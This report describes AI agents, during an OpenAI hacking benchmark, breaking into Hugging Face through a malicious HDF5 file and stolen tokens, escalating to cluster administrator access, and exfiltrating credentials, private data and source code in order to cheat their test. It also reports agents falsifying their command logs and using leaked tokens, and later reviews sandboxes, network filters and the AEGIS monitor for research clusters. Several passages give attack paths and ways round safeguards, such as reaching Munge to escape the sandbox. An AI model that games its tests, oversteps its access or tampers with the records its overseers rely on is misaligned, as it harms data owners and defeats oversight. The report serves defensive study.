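Hugging Face's servers automatically open uploaded datasets so that others can view the contents on the website. The agents needed an account to upload a dataset. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset, checked that they allowed uploads, and posted them on the message board.

Early the next morning, an agent uploaded the HDF5 file. An HDF5 file can refer to data stored in a separate file, and this one referred to the configuration of whatever machine opened it. One of Hugging Face's processing servers, or workers, followed the reference and returned the contents, including credentials for the company's production systems, as if they were rows of data. The agent had not yet run any of its own code on the worker.

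Unlike the poisoned job log, the HDF5 file contained no instructions for a language model. It exploited ordinary data-processing software, so a service can be vulnerable to this kind of attack even if it uses no AI.

That afternoon, agents ran their own commands by exploiting a second flaw, in how workers interpreted a dataset's description. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had closed the flaws that let datasets run code on its workers.

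### From one worker to several clusters

The agents eventually ran commands on 41 workers. They sent instructions to the workers and received results through a public Hugging Face dataset. A worker reading a dataset on its own company's platform would not look unusual.

Workers held or could obtain credentials for other parts of the system. The agents gained root privileges on at least one machine. Hugging Face's clusters run on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many machines. The agents also read a key for the tool that manages access to these clusters, and could use it to list about 54 destinations. By early on 12 July, they had administrator-level access to one cluster, and in another they had started a program with full access to the machine it ran on.

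According to OpenAI, the agents reached this point less than 13 hours after the first command on one worker. They had an unusual number of helpers, but in 2020 the team at Bath took longer than that just to block outgoing connections after its first warning.

Agents running the commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. They repeated the attack on one worker and copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. One of them tried to read the cluster's wider store of secrets but was denied access.

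The agents' progress then slowed. A large share of their runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Nobody has explained why. The remaining agents still took source code the following night, before Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

### What the agents took

OpenAI's report gives the most detailed list of the losses. Much of the stolen data concerned CyberGym, another test of hacking skill.

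| What the agents took | Amount | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| A private CyberGym archive | 16 MB | Encrypted it and posted it in five parts in a public dataset |
| A private CyberGym file from a user's account | 731 MB | Copied it to the hijacked server at Modal, then to OpenAI's test environment |
| Rows from private datasets | Ten in one case, a small subset in another | Read some and copied others into a public dataset |
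| Hugging Face's private source code | Four repositories | Downloaded it through the company's private network |
| Credentials for databases, cloud services, staff messaging and code | Dozens of outside API keys, among others | Shared some on the message board and used some to go further |

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean. One agent changed a private code repository and proposed an edit, but the change never reached a released product. OpenAI said that its own customers' data was unaffected. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether it had lost data belonging to customers or partners. The 731 MB file shows that at least one user's private data left Hugging Face's systems.

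A limit on outgoing volume would have caught only part of the exfiltration. With a limit of 100 MB a day, the large file would have taken more than a week to transfer, but the 16 MB archive and all the credentials would have passed on the first day. Encryption would have hidden the archive from software that scans for sensitive content.

Some of the stolen material was still publicly accessible in September. Swarm traces found it spread across a public link-shortening service and decoded more than 80,000 fragments of the agents' code and data. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used such services but did not know about this collection of links. It had revoked the stolen credentials in July, so they no longer worked. Copies of unpublished results or patient records could not have been revoked in this way.

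### What the agents wanted

All three investigations concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on their test, but they differ about what the agents hoped to find. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents wanted to "steal the test solutions". OpenAI also says they were looking for solutions online. Hugging Face hosts many benchmarks, so the agents had reason to expect it to have material about this one, and the CyberGym files they took fit that explanation.

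Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would reveal how to get past that check.

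The second account is probably more accurate, because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from commands. But the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents expected, so it would have accepted the flags even if the agents had not attacked Hugging Face.

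Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction of the intrusion, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). But the agents did ignore signs that the data was sensitive, according to Swarm traces. Someone whose unpublished data was taken from a cluster would suffer much the same loss whether or not the agents meant harm.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward for a correct answer, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the internal model. Wijk and colleagues did not examine training, so this explanation relies on OpenAI's own analysis.

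### How the two companies found out

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network scanning. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package repository as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the outage on 4 July, responders found that the agents had gained administrator rights, but the incident managers did not grasp the significance of the messages.

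Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself when the language models it uses to sort through security alerts connected several signals that pointed to a compromise. Its investigators then recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dated 9 to 13 July, from logs on a code sandbox the agents had used. The true number was higher, since the company reported tens of thousands of automated actions in its first notice.

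The investigators first tried to analyse the logs with hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to running GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. A computing centre could face the same problem during an incident, which is a further reason to have a tested local model available.

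OpenAI learned of its agents' role a week after the attack had ended. An alert on 19 July led its staff to a cache of Hugging Face credentials. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already done so because of the intrusion (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI now uses models to monitor its agents' reasoning and says the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It based that estimate on a replay of the incident, when it already knew how events had unfolded. A computing centre may not be able to copy the method, because its researchers use many different agents and providers may not share their models' full reasoning.

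Records of an agent's actions can also be unreliable if the agent can interfere with the recording software. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents had made the record show one command while a different one ran. These were small trials, and the agents had to take visible steps to set them up. Even so, a centre that relies on agents' logs would do better to collect them where the agents cannot interfere with them.

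### What carries over to a research cluster

Several conditions of this incident are rare in science. The agents were assigned to hack, whereas an agent cleaning climate data has no reason to start by looking for software flaws. Their main model had extra training in persistence and cooperation. OpenAI had also removed the safeguards that paying users get, and it ran tens of thousands of agents with very large budgets.

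The missing safeguards seem to have mattered a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they were given the instructions and software used in its commercial products. The reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and researchers who connect a model to their own software may not have these protections. The results still suggest that the rates in this incident are a poor guide to ordinary use.

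The weaknesses that the agents exploited are more familiar. Research centres, like Hugging Face, process data files from people they don't know. When a researcher opens a malicious HDF5 file herself, the program has only her access and returns the result to her. The danger is greater when a service opens the file and shows the result to someone else. A web portal that displays uploaded data or a pipeline that processes collaborators' files under a shared account might do this. Such a service should run without credentials or access to other users' files, so that a misleading reference in a file can't expose anything valuable.

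The compromise of Hugging Face's compute workers was dangerous because those workers had access to credentials. Jobs on research clusters can often read their owners' keys and tokens too. In the OpenAI incident, agents looked for such keys, tried them and shared the ones that worked. An exposed key that nobody has misused may therefore become more dangerous as agents become more willing to use the keys they find.

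OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had reasoned for longer. Blocked tasks are common in science too, because a file is missing, a licence has expired, or a dataset requires an approval that the researcher doesn't have. An agent that gets a permission error on a cluster might look for a colleague's readable copy of the data, which it could do without discovering a new vulnerability.

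Agents could also influence one another through shared storage, even without an attacker. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, but they found each other's traces on a server that they could all write to. Many clusters have scratch directories that are shared in the same way. One agent's note about a workaround, or a token left in a file, could lead the next agent further outside its task. Stricter separation between users would reduce this risk.

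### Other overreach in 2026

The case closest to scientific work happened at OpenAI in May. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not access. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the package repository asking for it. The next day, another agent with web access needed the same file. After public searches failed, it looked on Hugging Face and used an access token that a user of the site had exposed online, without the owner's permission. If the file had been under controlled access, the search could have breached the data's terms without any sophisticated hacking.

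In June, OpenAI's agents used several companies' websites to share answers to tasks that required them to fetch web pages. According to Swarm traces, they also tried to use the product of a start-up called Parse, whose founders learned of the attempt only in September.

Schmalbach describes a less dramatic case. An OpenAI model's operator had told it to report its results only on Slack, but the contribution rules in the repository it was working in called for a pull request, and the model opened a public one. The rules were ordinary and not an attack. Similarly, a project's README on a cluster might include an instruction to upload results to a public archive, and an agent could follow it while the data was still under embargo.

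The most serious of these incidents took place on OpenAI's own research infrastructure on 19 July, six days after the agents lost access to Hugging Face. Agents running a different internal model found a signing key and other material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package repository. They used these to make themselves administrators and then gained full control of a cluster. They read 956 secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

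The alert that eventually exposed the incident came at 12:03 that day, but responders did not begin stopping the test until 17:37, and the agents read the secrets in between. An alert therefore limits the damage only if a person or an automatic rule can stop the agents quickly.

These cases show that agents from one developer overstepped repeatedly in different settings. They can't show how often this happens, because most come from training or testing, where companies deliberately give models difficult or faulty tasks, and because the developer usually decides what to publish. METR's investigation did not cover whether the July behaviour was part of a broader pattern. According to The Decoder, in late July, shortly before agreeing the terms of that investigation with OpenAI, METR had called for independent investigators to trace such incidents to their causes in training. It said this could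 take weeks or months.

### Academic and national-laboratory clusters

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an agent stealing scientific data from an academic or national-laboratory cluster. Hugging Face is a commercial host, and the cluster that agents took over on 19 July belonged to an AI company. The closest evidence from a university is the Harvard study, which reported no theft.

Such a theft may still have occurred, and a centre might have trouble recognising one. Hugging Face recognised the intrusion because the agents were using stolen credentials on machines they were not authorised to use. An agent that took data from a research cluster under its user's valid account would not produce that sign. OpenAI had far more information about its agents than a computing centre would, including their reasoning, but connected them to the attack only after Hugging Face had published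 a notice.

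## A sandbox for agents on shared clusters

A computing centre that can't tell from its records when data has been stolen can still limit the damage by giving the agent access to less. In a sandbox, the operating system stops the agent from opening files outside a set boundary, even files that the user's account could open.

agent-sandbox is an open-source tool of this kind, with defaults meant for the login nodes of research clusters. Those defaults point to storage folders at the Fred Hutch Cancer Center in Seattle. The tool also gives agents a notice telling them to report attempts to break out to Fred Hutch's scientific computing group. In agent-sandbox's *Security Policy*, the developers call the tool a best-effort layer and "not a security product".

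### The debugging session inside the sandbox

To use this sandbox, the researcher whose job crashed overnight would type its name before the command that starts her agent. The sandbox's launcher would then build a restricted view of the file system and start the agent inside it.

According to agent-sandbox's *Configuration*, the agent can make lasting changes only in the project folder and in a few folders for its own settings and cache. The agent can see a few ordinary configuration files in the researcher's home directory, and anything else it writes there disappears when the session ends. The launcher always hides the folders that hold her SSH keys, cloud credentials and encryption keys.

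The launcher also removes secrets from the environment variables, the named values that a program receives when it starts. It drops any variable whose name ends in a word such as TOKEN or PASSWORD, so it can miss a secret with an unusual name. It keeps the model provider's API keys because some agents need them to log in.

The agent can't read other users' data unless the researcher adds the data's folder to its list of readable locations. In the tool's stronger configurations, the agent also can't list other people's running programs, so it can't read a key from a colleague's command line.

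In Li's job-log attack, the agent might still follow the planted text, but it couldn't open project B because B's folder would not exist in its view. This protection depends on which folders the researcher has added. The documentation warns that opening a whole lab's storage is convenient but exposes everything in it. She can instead write settings for a single project, which roughly approximates task scope. The sandbox can't separate two tasks that use the same folder.

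The agent's settings folder weakens the separation between projects because it stays readable in every project and can hold transcripts of earlier sessions. If the researcher used an agent on project B last week, the transcript may contain some of B's data, and an agent working on project A could read it. A separate settings folder for each project would prevent this.

The sandbox can also save the researcher time. In Claude Code, it automatically approves file reads, file edits and commands, because the operating system already limits what they can affect. She no longer has to approve hundreds of commands, but she is also less likely to notice a strange one.

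### Jobs in the same enclosure

Without further protection, an agent could escape the sandbox by submitting a job. The job would start on another machine with the user's full permissions, and it could read the SSH keys that the sandbox had hidden.

Slurm often uses a service called Munge to confirm who is submitting a job. An earlier version of the sandbox replaced Slurm's submission commands with its own but left Munge within the agent's reach, so a program could bypass the replacements by contacting Munge directly. The current version hides Munge and the real Slurm commands, and runs a proxy called the chaperon outside the sandbox, as agent-sandbox's *Chaperon* explains.

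When the agent submits a job in the usual way, a stand-in command passes the request to the chaperon. The chaperon checks that the job will run in the project folder and that each option is on its list of about 40 permitted options. It then writes and submits a new job script that starts the original one inside the same sandbox. Slurm writes a job's output file from outside the sandbox, so on the stronger configurations the chaperon also directs that file to a folder within the project.

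The chaperon labels each job, and by default the agent can list or cancel only jobs that came from sandboxes in the same project. The chaperon logs the options of every request and the reason for each refusal. By default, it leaves out the scripts, which might contain keys or patient data.

Sandboxing makes some legitimate work harder. The chaperon rejects any option that isn't on its list and doesn't support interactive sessions on compute nodes. Each sandbox has a private temporary folder, which breaks a method that some parallel programs use to exchange data, so users have to turn off the private folder for those jobs. The chaperon's developers say nobody has formally audited it.

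### Three ways to build the enclosure

The sandbox relies on features of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or start a program. A mount namespace gives a process its own version of the directory tree, and the process cannot see or open folders left out of it. A process namespace similarly limits which running programs the process can see. A filter called seccomp blocks types of kernel request that attackers have exploited and that scientific software rarely needs. Landlock, another kernel feature, restricts a process to a list of permitted folders without changing its directory tree.

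A process can tighten these restrictions but not loosen them, and the programs it starts have the same limits. A script the agent writes therefore can't open anything the agent couldn't.

The tool can build the enclosure with any of three backends.

| Backend | What it needs | What it isolates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | A system that lets ordinary users create namespaces | Files, programs, shared memory and access to Slurm | Ubuntu 24.04 blocks it until an administrator permits it |
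| Firejail | Installation with root privileges | Much the same as Bubblewrap | Its own flaws, including 12 known ways for a local user to gain root |
| Landlock | A kernel from 2021 or later, and no administrator | Files only | The agent can act through programs outside the enclosure |

Landlock is much weaker because it controls access to files but not contact with programs already running outside the sandbox. Some of those programs run commands with the user's full access. agent-sandbox's *Admin Hardening Options* tells administrators who rely on Landlock to switch off one such service, which takes a single command. Even then, an agent can reach Munge and submit jobs that run outside the sandbox.

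By default the tool tries Bubblewrap, then Firejail, then Landlock, so the same command can give strong protection on one node and weak protection on another. A banner at the start of the session names the backend, but a researcher may not know how much protection that backend gives. A centre could avoid the problem by requiring Bubblewrap, so that the agent doesn't start where Bubblewrap is unavailable.

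### The network stays open

An agent that uses a hosted model needs a network connection. According to agent-sandbox's *Architecture*, this is why the developers originally left the network open on all three backends. The sandbox reduces what an agent can steal, but the agent can still send out any data left inside the sandbox.

Apache Magpie, whose agents handle details of unpublished software vulnerabilities, has a similar set-up. Its documentation says this "does not eliminate that risk; it reduces it to the project tree". On a research cluster, the project folder may hold the most valuable data, such as the participants' records in the genomic example.

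Hiding keys is still worthwhile, since no practical limit on outgoing volume would stop the theft of one.

Newer versions add a network filter with four modes, which agent-sandbox's *Network filter* describes.

| Mode | What the agent can reach | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Everything the node can reach | Nothing |
| Filtered (default) | The web and most other services | Sending mail, some old login services |
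| Proxied | Destinations that a proxy permits | Direct SSH, communication between nodes in parallel jobs |
| Isolated | Nothing outside the sandbox | Hosted models, package downloads |

The developers designed the default mode to stop agents from sending mail in the researcher's name. Mail servers on clusters often accept messages from any local user without a password. The filter blocks the port numbers that mail uses but leaves web traffic open. The tool's default blocklist also includes websites where anyone can post text or upload files, but the filtered mode ignores entries that are website names. It doesn't warn the user about this unless she has turned on detailed messages.

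The filtered mode does not work on some nodes with older kernels. By default, the tool then warns the user and opens the network completely. A centre can configure it to use a stricter mode or refuse to start instead.

The ban on mail also appears to conflict with the notice that agents receive, which tells them to record any escape attempt in the system log and email it to the user and the scientific computing group. With Bubblewrap and the default settings, the sandbox replaces the mail programs with stand-ins that block sending, so the email would probably never arrive. A centre that adopts the tool should test this reporting route and replace Fred Hutch's address with its own.

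### An allowlist for outgoing connections

The proxied mode gives the sandbox a separate network namespace, which is a private set of network connections, with no direct connection to the outside. Programs can reach the outside only through a proxy on the host machine, so a program that ignores the proxy settings cannot connect. The proxy checks each requested destination before connecting and always rejects private network addresses, including the one where cloud machines obtain their credentials.

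The proxy normally permits any destination that isn't on its blocklist. An administrator can instead block everything except listed destinations, such as a model provider and the main package repositories. With this allowlist, a hijacked agent could no longer send files to an arbitrary server.

The sandbox hinders exploratory work because researchers regularly need a new data archive, a journal's website or a package from an unfamiliar host, and someone has to approve each one. The proxy also blocks MPI, the standard system for exchanging data between processes on many nodes during a calculation. Since the chaperon puts jobs in the same kind of sandbox, strict settings could break the large parallel jobs that clusters are built for. Memory use is a smaller problem. Each sandbox needs about 50 MB for the proxy and its link, so 20 agents would need about 1 GB, which matters on a login node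 that allows each user only 8 to 16 GB.

A centre could keep the proxy around the agent's session and relax the network rules for the jobs the agent submits. That would be reasonable where compute nodes have no internet access. Compute nodes at the Kempner Institute do have internet access, so a job there could then send out data that the proxy would block the agent from sending.

Even a short allowlist leaves some ways to send data out, such as a code host or the provider's file service used in the Cowork attack. NVIDIA's OpenShell, another sandbox for agents, ties each permitted address to particular programs. By default, only the version-control program Git can contact GitHub, so a script the agent writes can't send files there directly. But Git can also upload files, and preventing this requires controlling which account and repository the agent uses, as well as the address.

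### Network rules and separate accounts

Administrators can also apply network rules in the kernel. agent-sandbox recommends rules that identify every sandboxed process and block its access to SSH and internal services. Programs need no proxy settings, and researchers can still use the web. The stated purpose is to keep agents away from other machines, and the developers are less concerned about bulk transfers because an agent can already send data out through its model. The rules would help contain an intrusion like the one in 2020, when attackers moved from one centre to the next, but they would not stop an agent from sending a project's data off the cluster.

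A more thorough option is to give each researcher's agent its own account. Ordinary file permissions would then keep the agent out of the researcher's private files, even without a sandbox. The audit log would also record the agent's actions separately from the researcher's, which addresses the attribution problem at Harvard. The agent would have its own workspace, group memberships and limits on computing time.

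This takes a lot of administrative work, since staff would have to create the accounts and groups, set up each one in Slurm, and decide which shared datasets agents may read. If every agent in a lab could read all of the lab's shared data, an agent might still open project B while working on project A. A sandbox would still be useful for limiting a particular session.

### Credentials held outside the agent

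The chaperon is an example of credential brokering, in which a trusted program holds a credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. The agent can submit jobs through the chaperon without access to Munge. The same approach could work for code repositories and data archives. NanoClaw, a system that runs agents in separate containers, has an optional setting that forces all their traffic through a credential gateway, their only route to the internet.

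A hijacked agent could still misuse a service through the broker during its session, for example by uploading files to a repository that the broker allows. But it could not copy the key for someone else to use later. The broker can also restrict each request, as the Karlsruhe centre does by limiting each automated SSH key to one command.

If an agent must hold a credential itself, a short lifetime limits the harm from a leak. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a log the following week. Automatic expiry would help with the neglected keys that GitGuardian found still working years after they leaked.

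Short-lived tokens are poorly suited to clusters, where a job may spend days in the queue and a token issued at submission could expire before the job starts. Agents can also run for days. A broker would have to issue a new token when the job began and renew it while the job ran. If the broker failed, many people's work could stop at once, and an intruder who took control of it could use every credential it held.

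In *Sandboxing AI agents in Linux*, Senko considers key-inserting proxies difficult to set up and suggests project-specific keys as an easier alternative. Similarly, agent-sandbox recommends an SSH key that gives access to only one repository, or a token with narrow permissions. A researcher can do this without waiting for her centre. If the key leaks, whoever finds it can access one repository instead of every machine she uses.

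### Reviewing results before release

Even one permitted connection may be too many for patient records. A secure research environment keeps the data in a closed system where approved researchers work, and staff review their results before anything leaves. For example, a reviewer might reject a table with only two patients in a category because someone could recognise them.

An agent with a hosted model doesn't fit this arrangement, because each prompt releases data from the environment. The output of every command could go into a prompt, and no human reviewer could keep up with agents as fast as those at Harvard. The model would have to run inside the environment, which some facilities, such as UK LLC, currently forbid. If the facility allowed it, the agent could work with the records as often as needed, and staff would review only the final results.

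The main drawback for researchers is delay. If they find a mistake in a released table, they have to correct it and wait for another review. They also can't download a missing package whenever an agent needs one. Agents could add to the reviewers' workload by producing more results for each researcher. Tables are fairly easy to check, but a long program or a trained model could contain participants' data in a form that a reviewer would not notice.

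A centre could instead keep its most sensitive data away from agents and let them use the rest. In May 2026, a staff member at the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genomics centre, asked other cluster specialists how they handled the risks from agents. Sayed (2026) replied in *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?* and described a setup where agents may work freely on non-critical data, while critical and clinical data are kept in a protected zone, with a backup copy that no agent can reach. The backup protects against deletion, but the data stay confidential only if agents can't read the originals either. Researchers with clinical data would have to work without an agent, though they might benefit greatly from one.

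### Instructions, command filters and system limits

A centre can tell an agent what not to do, check its commands before they run, or use the operating system to block some actions. Instructions take the least effort. Without them, according to agent-sandbox, an agent that can't open a file tends to treat this as a fault and try to fix it, for instance by installing a package or asking for administrator rights. The tool gives the agent a notice that the restriction is deliberate and that any request to get round it should be treated as prompt injection. A hijacked agent may ignore the notice, so the developers use it only to supplement the sandbox.

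USC CARC relies more on checking commands. It has installed a safety layer, which it calls a harness, for Claude Code and Codex on all its login and compute nodes. The agent first receives a file of local rules. Fixed permissions then deny some actions, such as writing to system files, and require the user's approval for others. Finally, a program examines each proposed command or file action, blocks it, allows it or asks the user, and records the decision in an audit log.

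The harness can enforce rules that depend on context. For example, it stops heavy computation on a login node but allows the same program on a compute node, which file restrictions can't do. It also prompts the researcher before an agent submits a job or uploads code to a repository, so they can stop a leak through GitHub. But USC CARC describes no general block on reading another project's files, so the job-log attack might still reach project B.

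Staff tested the final check with hundreds of artificial commands, then ran agents through more than 60 realistic scenarios during a maintenance period and adjusted the rules. They also ask users to report anything that blocks legitimate work. Approval requests can also delay work when nobody is there to answer. For example, an agent that finishes a corrected script at midnight may have to wait until morning to submit it.

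Zheng and colleagues think this kind of check could be useful for rejecting commands that contain a credential, make a shared file readable by everyone or loosen a sandbox. But they argue that filtering commands is not enough, because an agent can reach the same result through a script or another programming language. A kernel restriction applies when a program tries to open a file, whatever command started the program.

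The software that enforces a limit must also be outside the agent's control. Some coding agents come with their sandboxes switched off, according to NCC Group, a security company. Others let a failed command run again without the sandbox. agent-sandbox has no such option, but a user can still start her agent without the sandbox. agent-sandbox's *Admin-Owned Sandbox Installation* describes how an administrator can set rules that she can't weaken within the tool, but these rules don't force her to use the tool.

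The same problem affects the USC harness. Users can't loosen the administrator's settings in the supported version of an agent, but they can install their own copy. USC CARC acknowledges that a firm boundary across the cluster also needs controls on the network and credentials.

Purdue's computing centre, by contrast, has withdrawn the settings it used to publish for five agents and described as enforced on its clusters. After testing, it concluded that a system-wide file "does not reliably control" software that users install themselves, according to Purdue RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)*. Purdue now gives agents information about each cluster and leaves permissions to the users. This avoids a false sense of security but removes protection from people who would have kept the default settings. USC's approach seems better for preventing accidents, provided the centre doesn't rely on it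 to stop a determined user or a hijacked agent.

Zheng and colleagues leave open how to combine command checks with system restrictions without blocking scientific workflows. For example, if a job needs a library in project B's folder, the sandbox will hide the library along with B's data. The agent may report that the library is missing and install another version, which could change the results of the analysis. The researcher would have to recognise the cause and make that one folder visible to the agent.

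*Permission Denied*, an August 2026 study by Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, tested 12 combinations of models and agent software under three levels of restriction. Vaughan (2026), in *The Hardened Agent Playbook*, reports that running agents without administrator rights and with limited credentials and network access reduced their success rate by up to about 8 percentage points. A stricter level, with a read-only file system, compulsory audit logs and a network allowlist, reduced it by up to 18.3 points and raised the cost by up to 167.3%.

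These are the largest losses rather than the average. The benchmark has 89 tasks, including some in scientific computing, and agents normally attempt them with administrator rights and an open network, according to Vaughan. Ordinary cluster users never have administrator rights, so part of the measured loss would not be new to them. A centre would learn more by comparing agents under its existing user permissions with the same agents inside a sandbox, on jobs that its researchers run.

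## AEGIS, a monitor that checks agents against their task

AEGIS, which Li and colleagues built for research clusters, is a monitor that records what an agent does and triggers a response when the agent breaks a rule. It leaves files in place, whereas a sandbox hides them before the agent starts work. AEGIS takes its rules from the user's task, so it can raise an alarm when an agent opens a file that the user's account has permission to open but the task doesn't need.

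The developers call this behavioural attestation. Attestation usually means a machine produces signed evidence that it is running the right software, whereas AEGIS produces signed evidence of an agent's actions. Its developers assume that some prompt injections will succeed, so they try to detect the actions that follow.

### A profile for a genomics job

Before the agent starts, AEGIS needs a profile that lists what the task allows. The user can write one, choose a template for a common kind of work, or have a language model draft one from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's Slurm ID so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive profile.

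Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why her genomics analysis is failing. The data's terms of use forbid sending records to an outside provider, so the agent uses a model on the university's own server. Her profile might contain the following rules, one for each of the five areas AEGIS covers.

| Area | Rule for this job |
|---|---|
| Data | Read the project's input folder and write to its results folder; open no other project and no SSH keys; read at most 50 GB |
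| Network | Contact only the university's model server; send at most 200 MB an hour |
| Tools | Run Python, the analysis program and ordinary file commands, but no file-transfer programs |
| Execution | Use one node and 64 GB of memory for up to eight hours |
| Data flow | Exchange no files with other agents |

The numbers are invented, but the network allowance has to be about this large. An agent that resends 800 kB of conversation with every command sends about 170 MB an hour at Harvard's median command rate.

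### One violation, from file to response

As in Li's job-log attack, text planted in the failed job's log directs the agent to a file in the researcher's other project, B. Her account has permission to open that file.

A program on the compute node records the access using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. According to *AgentSight* (2025), which describes another eBPF monitor for agents, this method is safe enough for machines in daily use because the kernel first checks that each program will finish and won't corrupt memory. AEGIS records six kinds of kernel request: opening a file, reading, writing, connecting to an address, sending data and starting a program. Zheng and colleagues say that eBPF could have collected their Harvard data more efficiently, but that using it would have meant adding code to the kernel of a production system.

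The node sends a signed report to a central verifier once a second. The report gives what the agent accessed, how much data it read and wrote, and a digital fingerprint of its process. The verifier also issues random challenges so that a node can't delay its reports.

The verifier compares the report with the profile, finds the file from project B and records a violation. It stores its decision in a log where each entry depends on the one before, so later tampering leaves a trace. It also keeps a map of the files and addresses that every monitored agent on the cluster has used. If one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards, the verifier flags a possible hidden channel. This example has only one agent, so the forbidden file is the only violation.

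AEGIS then acts through Slurm. It has four responses, each with a weakness when the aim is to stop exfiltration.

| Violation | Response | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Limit the agent's processor time and memory | A slowed agent can still send a key |
| Moderate | Withdraw its access to shared storage | It can still send what it has already read |
| Severe | Suspend the job | Other jobs that the agent submitted may keep running |
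| Critical | End the job and revoke the credentials | Unsaved work is lost, and stolen data stays stolen |

If the verifier treats the access to project B as severe, Slurm suspends the job and the researcher learns that her agent opened a file she never mentioned. The file's contents may have reached the model, but they are still inside the university because the model runs on the university's server. If an outside provider hosted the model, the agent's tool could have sent the contents to that provider before the node's next report was due.

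The moderate response is hard to apply because the agent shares the researcher's account, so withdrawing access could also lock her out and break her other jobs. This is another reason to give agents separate accounts.

### What the half-second delay means

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on one 256-core machine with four kinds of attack, three times each.

| Attack | Detected | Median delay | Median data sent before detection |
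|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text in a shared file | 3 of 3 | 500.27 ms | 68 bytes |
| Planted text in a temporary folder shared by two users' jobs | 3 of 3 | 500.13 ms | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | 3 of 3 | 500.19 ms | 519 bytes |
| Agents working together | 3 of 3 | 500.19 ms | 503 bytes |

The delays are almost identical because the researchers launched each attack halfway through a reporting interval. When they shortened the interval from one second to 100 milliseconds, the delay fell to 50 milliseconds, and with a ten-second interval it rose to five seconds. A real attack could start at any point in the interval, so with the standard one-second interval the delay would vary from almost nothing to a full second. Suspending the job takes further time, which the paper does not report.

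The byte counts depend on how much the attacks tried to send. In a separate set of controlled runs, the first three attacks sent 68, 50 and 519 bytes in total, the same amounts as in the table, so they had probably sent everything before AEGIS detected them. An attacker with more data could have sent more, since half a second at one gigabit per second is enough for about 60 MB.

Each of the last two attacks sent more data than a private SSH key contains (about 400 bytes), so a key could be sent out before AEGIS detected the theft. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS does not prevent the first step of an attack and that some resources may need rules that block an action immediately.

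Keys need such a rule, or a sandbox that hides them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which draws on six months of attacks by the company's own testers, also recommends keeping secrets out of an agent's reach and blocking every outgoing connection that isn't on an approved list. NVIDIA sells AI systems and promotes its own sandbox in the article, but both recommendations follow from how small a key is.

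### How AEGIS compares with other defences

Li and colleagues also replayed the four attacks against their own versions of four simpler defences. Data-loss prevention, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two attacks. Software that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none, and AEGIS caught all four.

The paper compares the defences one at a time, while a computing centre would normally run several together. File auditing detects access to sensitive files and network tools flag unfamiliar destinations, so together they might catch more than either does alone. The paper argues that only a monitor that links agents can detect the attack by agents working together. But in the test on the real machine, that attack also opened a forbidden path, which a file audit might have caught.

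In an ablation test, the researchers removed parts of AEGIS to see what each contributed. Without limits on data volume, checks for sensitive files, links between agents or a list of known injection patterns, AEGIS missed one of the four attacks. With only a basic list of permitted paths, it missed all four. A centre that used only such a list would have little protection against these attacks.

AEGIS's complete detection in the controlled test partly reflects the test's design, because the researchers matched each attack to the one mechanism that would catch it. The list of injection patterns is off by default, and without it AEGIS detects only three of the four attacks. The researchers themselves criticise pattern matching because attackers can disguise their text. On the real machine, AEGIS caught the compromised tool more robustly, by recording its access to a sensitive file and its attempt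 to send data out.

The monitoring adds little overhead to most work. Programs that only opened files took 24.0% longer under AEGIS, and programs that only read data took 28.3% longer, but few real programs do only that. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time at the one-second setting. In a controlled study with mixed work, the total overhead rose from 1.10% with ten agents to 4.01% with 500. It was 0.33% for jobs that mostly calculate and 3.87% for jobs that mostly read and write. Agents tend to read many small files, so their overhead is likely to be near the upper end. Li and colleagues don't regard their single central verifier as the final design for clusters with thousands of nodes.

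### How many false alarms

AEGIS raised no alerts during six harmless workflows, which contained 42 actions in total. The workflows included a genomics analysis, two agents that were allowed to cooperate, and an agent that sent its model nearly as much data as its profile permitted.

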